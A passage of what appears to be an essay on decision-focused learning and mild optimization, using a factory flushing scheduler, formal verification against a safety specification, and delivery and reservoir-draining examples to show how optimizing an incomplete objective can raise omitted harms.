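On the portfolio and game-map problems, all the methods that ran held up well. On the knapsack problem, several decision-focused models made good decisions from forecasts far from the truth, and these models tended to be more vulnerable. Models with the lowest initial regret generally withstood the attack on forecasts but lost the most under the attack on decisions. Farhat suggests that a model is more robust if its good decisions come from accurate forecasts.

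The three problems differ in many other ways, so they can't establish that explanation. Two-stage training was also tested only against the attack on forecasts. The attack on decisions used each method's own approximate gradient, so a method may look robust because a poor gradient weakened the attack. The results are still a reason to check a decision-trained model's forecasts even when its regret is low.

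Together, these studies support the third premise only when the planner has good information about options not taken, data that cover the decisions the optimizer will choose, and enough time to learn after conditions change.

### The perfect scheduler

Suppose a factory has to flush its tanks once a day. Flushing costs 100 by day and 80 at night, when electricity is cheaper. The river beside the factory runs low at night, and a night flush does damage worth 50 to people downstream. The factory's objective includes only its own costs.

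Experienced operators flush at night on 10% of days. A poorly trained scheduler, which misjudges electricity prices, flushes at night on 60% of days, and a perfectly trained one always does. The table also includes a quantilizer with q = 0.5 that starts from the operators' habits and flushes at night on 20% of days, twice as often as they do.

| Scheduler | Factory's cost | Measured regret | Omitted harm | Total cost |
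|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 98 | 18 | 5 | 103 |
| Quantilizer | 96 | 16 | 10 | 106 |
| Poorly trained | 88 | 8 | 30 | 118 |
| Perfectly trained | 80 | 0 | 50 | 130 |

The perfectly trained scheduler has no measured regret but the highest total cost. The factory pays exactly the 80 it expected, so there is also no disappointment, and its records don't show the damage.

To state this generally, write m(w) for the measured cost of a decision, h(w) for the omitted harm, and w° for the decision with the lowest total cost. If the optimizer picks ŵ,

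true regret = [m(ŵ) − m(w°)] + [h(ŵ) − h(w°)]

When measured regret is zero, the first bracket is zero or negative, so true regret can't exceed the second bracket, the difference in omitted harm. That difference can still be large. In the example, true regret is (80 − 100) + (50 − 0) = 30.

Better training doesn't always increase the omitted harm. If a night flush did damage worth only 10, the perfectly trained scheduler would have the lowest total cost in the table. Shorter delivery routes also burn less fuel, whether or not the firm counts emissions. Better training is dangerous when the harmful options look cheap, which is common because skipping a precaution saves money and the objective leaves out the added danger.

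One remedy is to let people inspect the plan. Amad and van der Schaar note that full simulations let users weigh criteria that a formal reward may not capture. For example, a person who saw the river level in a simulation might object to the night flush. But decision-targeted training gives more weight to the variables that affect the reward, so it could make the simulated river level less accurate. The 17% increase in average prediction error doesn't show which variables the model predicts less accurately.

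### Proof against a written specification

Some researchers want to verify plans before anyone acts on them. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe systems with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that, according to the world model, the AI meets the specification.

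With a verifier, a specification can rule out particular outcomes in every case the world model allows, which decision-focused training doesn't do. If the factory's specification prohibits flushing when the river is low, the scheduler can't accept the damage in exchange for cheaper electricity.

The proof is still only as reliable as the world model, and a search for the best plan can exploit the model's errors. This is the optimizer's curse applied to a constraint. Suppose a specification limits the chance of an accident, and an optimizer considers 1,000 plans that all exceed the limit. If the world model has an independent 1% chance of wrongly rating each plan as safe, the probability that at least one dangerous plan passes is above 99.9%, even though every step of its proof is valid.

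In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) address this uncertainty by considering many hypotheses about the world. They derive upper limits on the probability of harm by searching for hypotheses that are both cautious and plausible given the data. A system could reject any action for which this limit is too high. Someone must first define the harm, so the method protects against uncertainty about the world but not against omissions from the specification.

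Training the world model to produce low-cost decisions could also make verification harder. Such a model can be inaccurate wherever errors don't change the cheapest decision, but the verifier may need accurate predictions there. For example, the factory's model could have zero regret without predicting the river level at all. An analyst who wants to verify a plan should therefore train and test the world model on the quantities in the specification as well as on cost.

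A specification does not have to list everything people value, and a few firm prohibitions may prevent the worst outcomes. This makes the specification easier to write, but someone still has to think to include the river. A specification could instead limit how far a plan departs from established practice, which would reintroduce mild optimization as a constraint.

### Daily deliveries and draining a reservoir

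The four premises are most plausible for a delivery firm that knows the past travel time on every road. It makes thousands of similar trips, its vans barely affect traffic, and it can test the model on recent mornings before using it. A bad route delays a van by a few minutes, and the firm can correct the model the next day. Customers and drivers will also report many of the problems that the objective leaves out.

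Supporters of mild optimization can reply that complaints reach the firm only after the harm, and that some harms never produce complaints. Routes past a school might slightly raise the risk of an accident for years before one occurs. This is a good reason for a few fixed rules about schools and driving hours, but it hardly justifies 540 extra hours of driving a year as a general precaution, unless the firm suspects a serious harm that it can't identify.

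Suppose a water authority has to drain a reservoir once to repair its dam. The specification covers flooding and drinking water but omits riverbank stability. The modeled optimum is a fast draining schedule that nobody has tried, and it saves 1 million more than the engineers' usual schedule. Suppose also that the fast schedule could cause a landslide costing 200 million and the usual one could not. The fast schedule is then worthwhile only if the probability of a landslide is below 0.5%.

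Decision-focused training can't estimate that probability from records with no data on landslides. Even if the authority knew what to look for, it would need about 600 comparable drainings without a landslide to be 95% confident that the risk was below 0.5%. It also won't have a second round in which to learn from a mistake. Giving up 1 million to keep a schedule with a good safety record is reasonable here.

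The strongest objection to mild optimization is that a safety record may not apply to a new situation. If the dam is already cracking, the usual slow schedule could be more dangerous than a faster one, and a rule that keeps the authority close to past practice would favour the usual schedule. In an unprecedented emergency, a quantilizer may also have no trusted plans to draw from. The authority would then do better to improve its model and have engineers search for harms it leaves out.

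Where trusted plans do exist, the authority can combine a decision-trained model with a mild optimizer, but the model has to be trained for that use. A model trained for the exact optimum only needs to rank the best plan first, and its ranking of the others may be poor. A quantilizer uses the model's ranking of all the trusted plans to determine which fall in the top fraction. The analyst should therefore score the training decisions under the same cautious rule that will choose the final plan.
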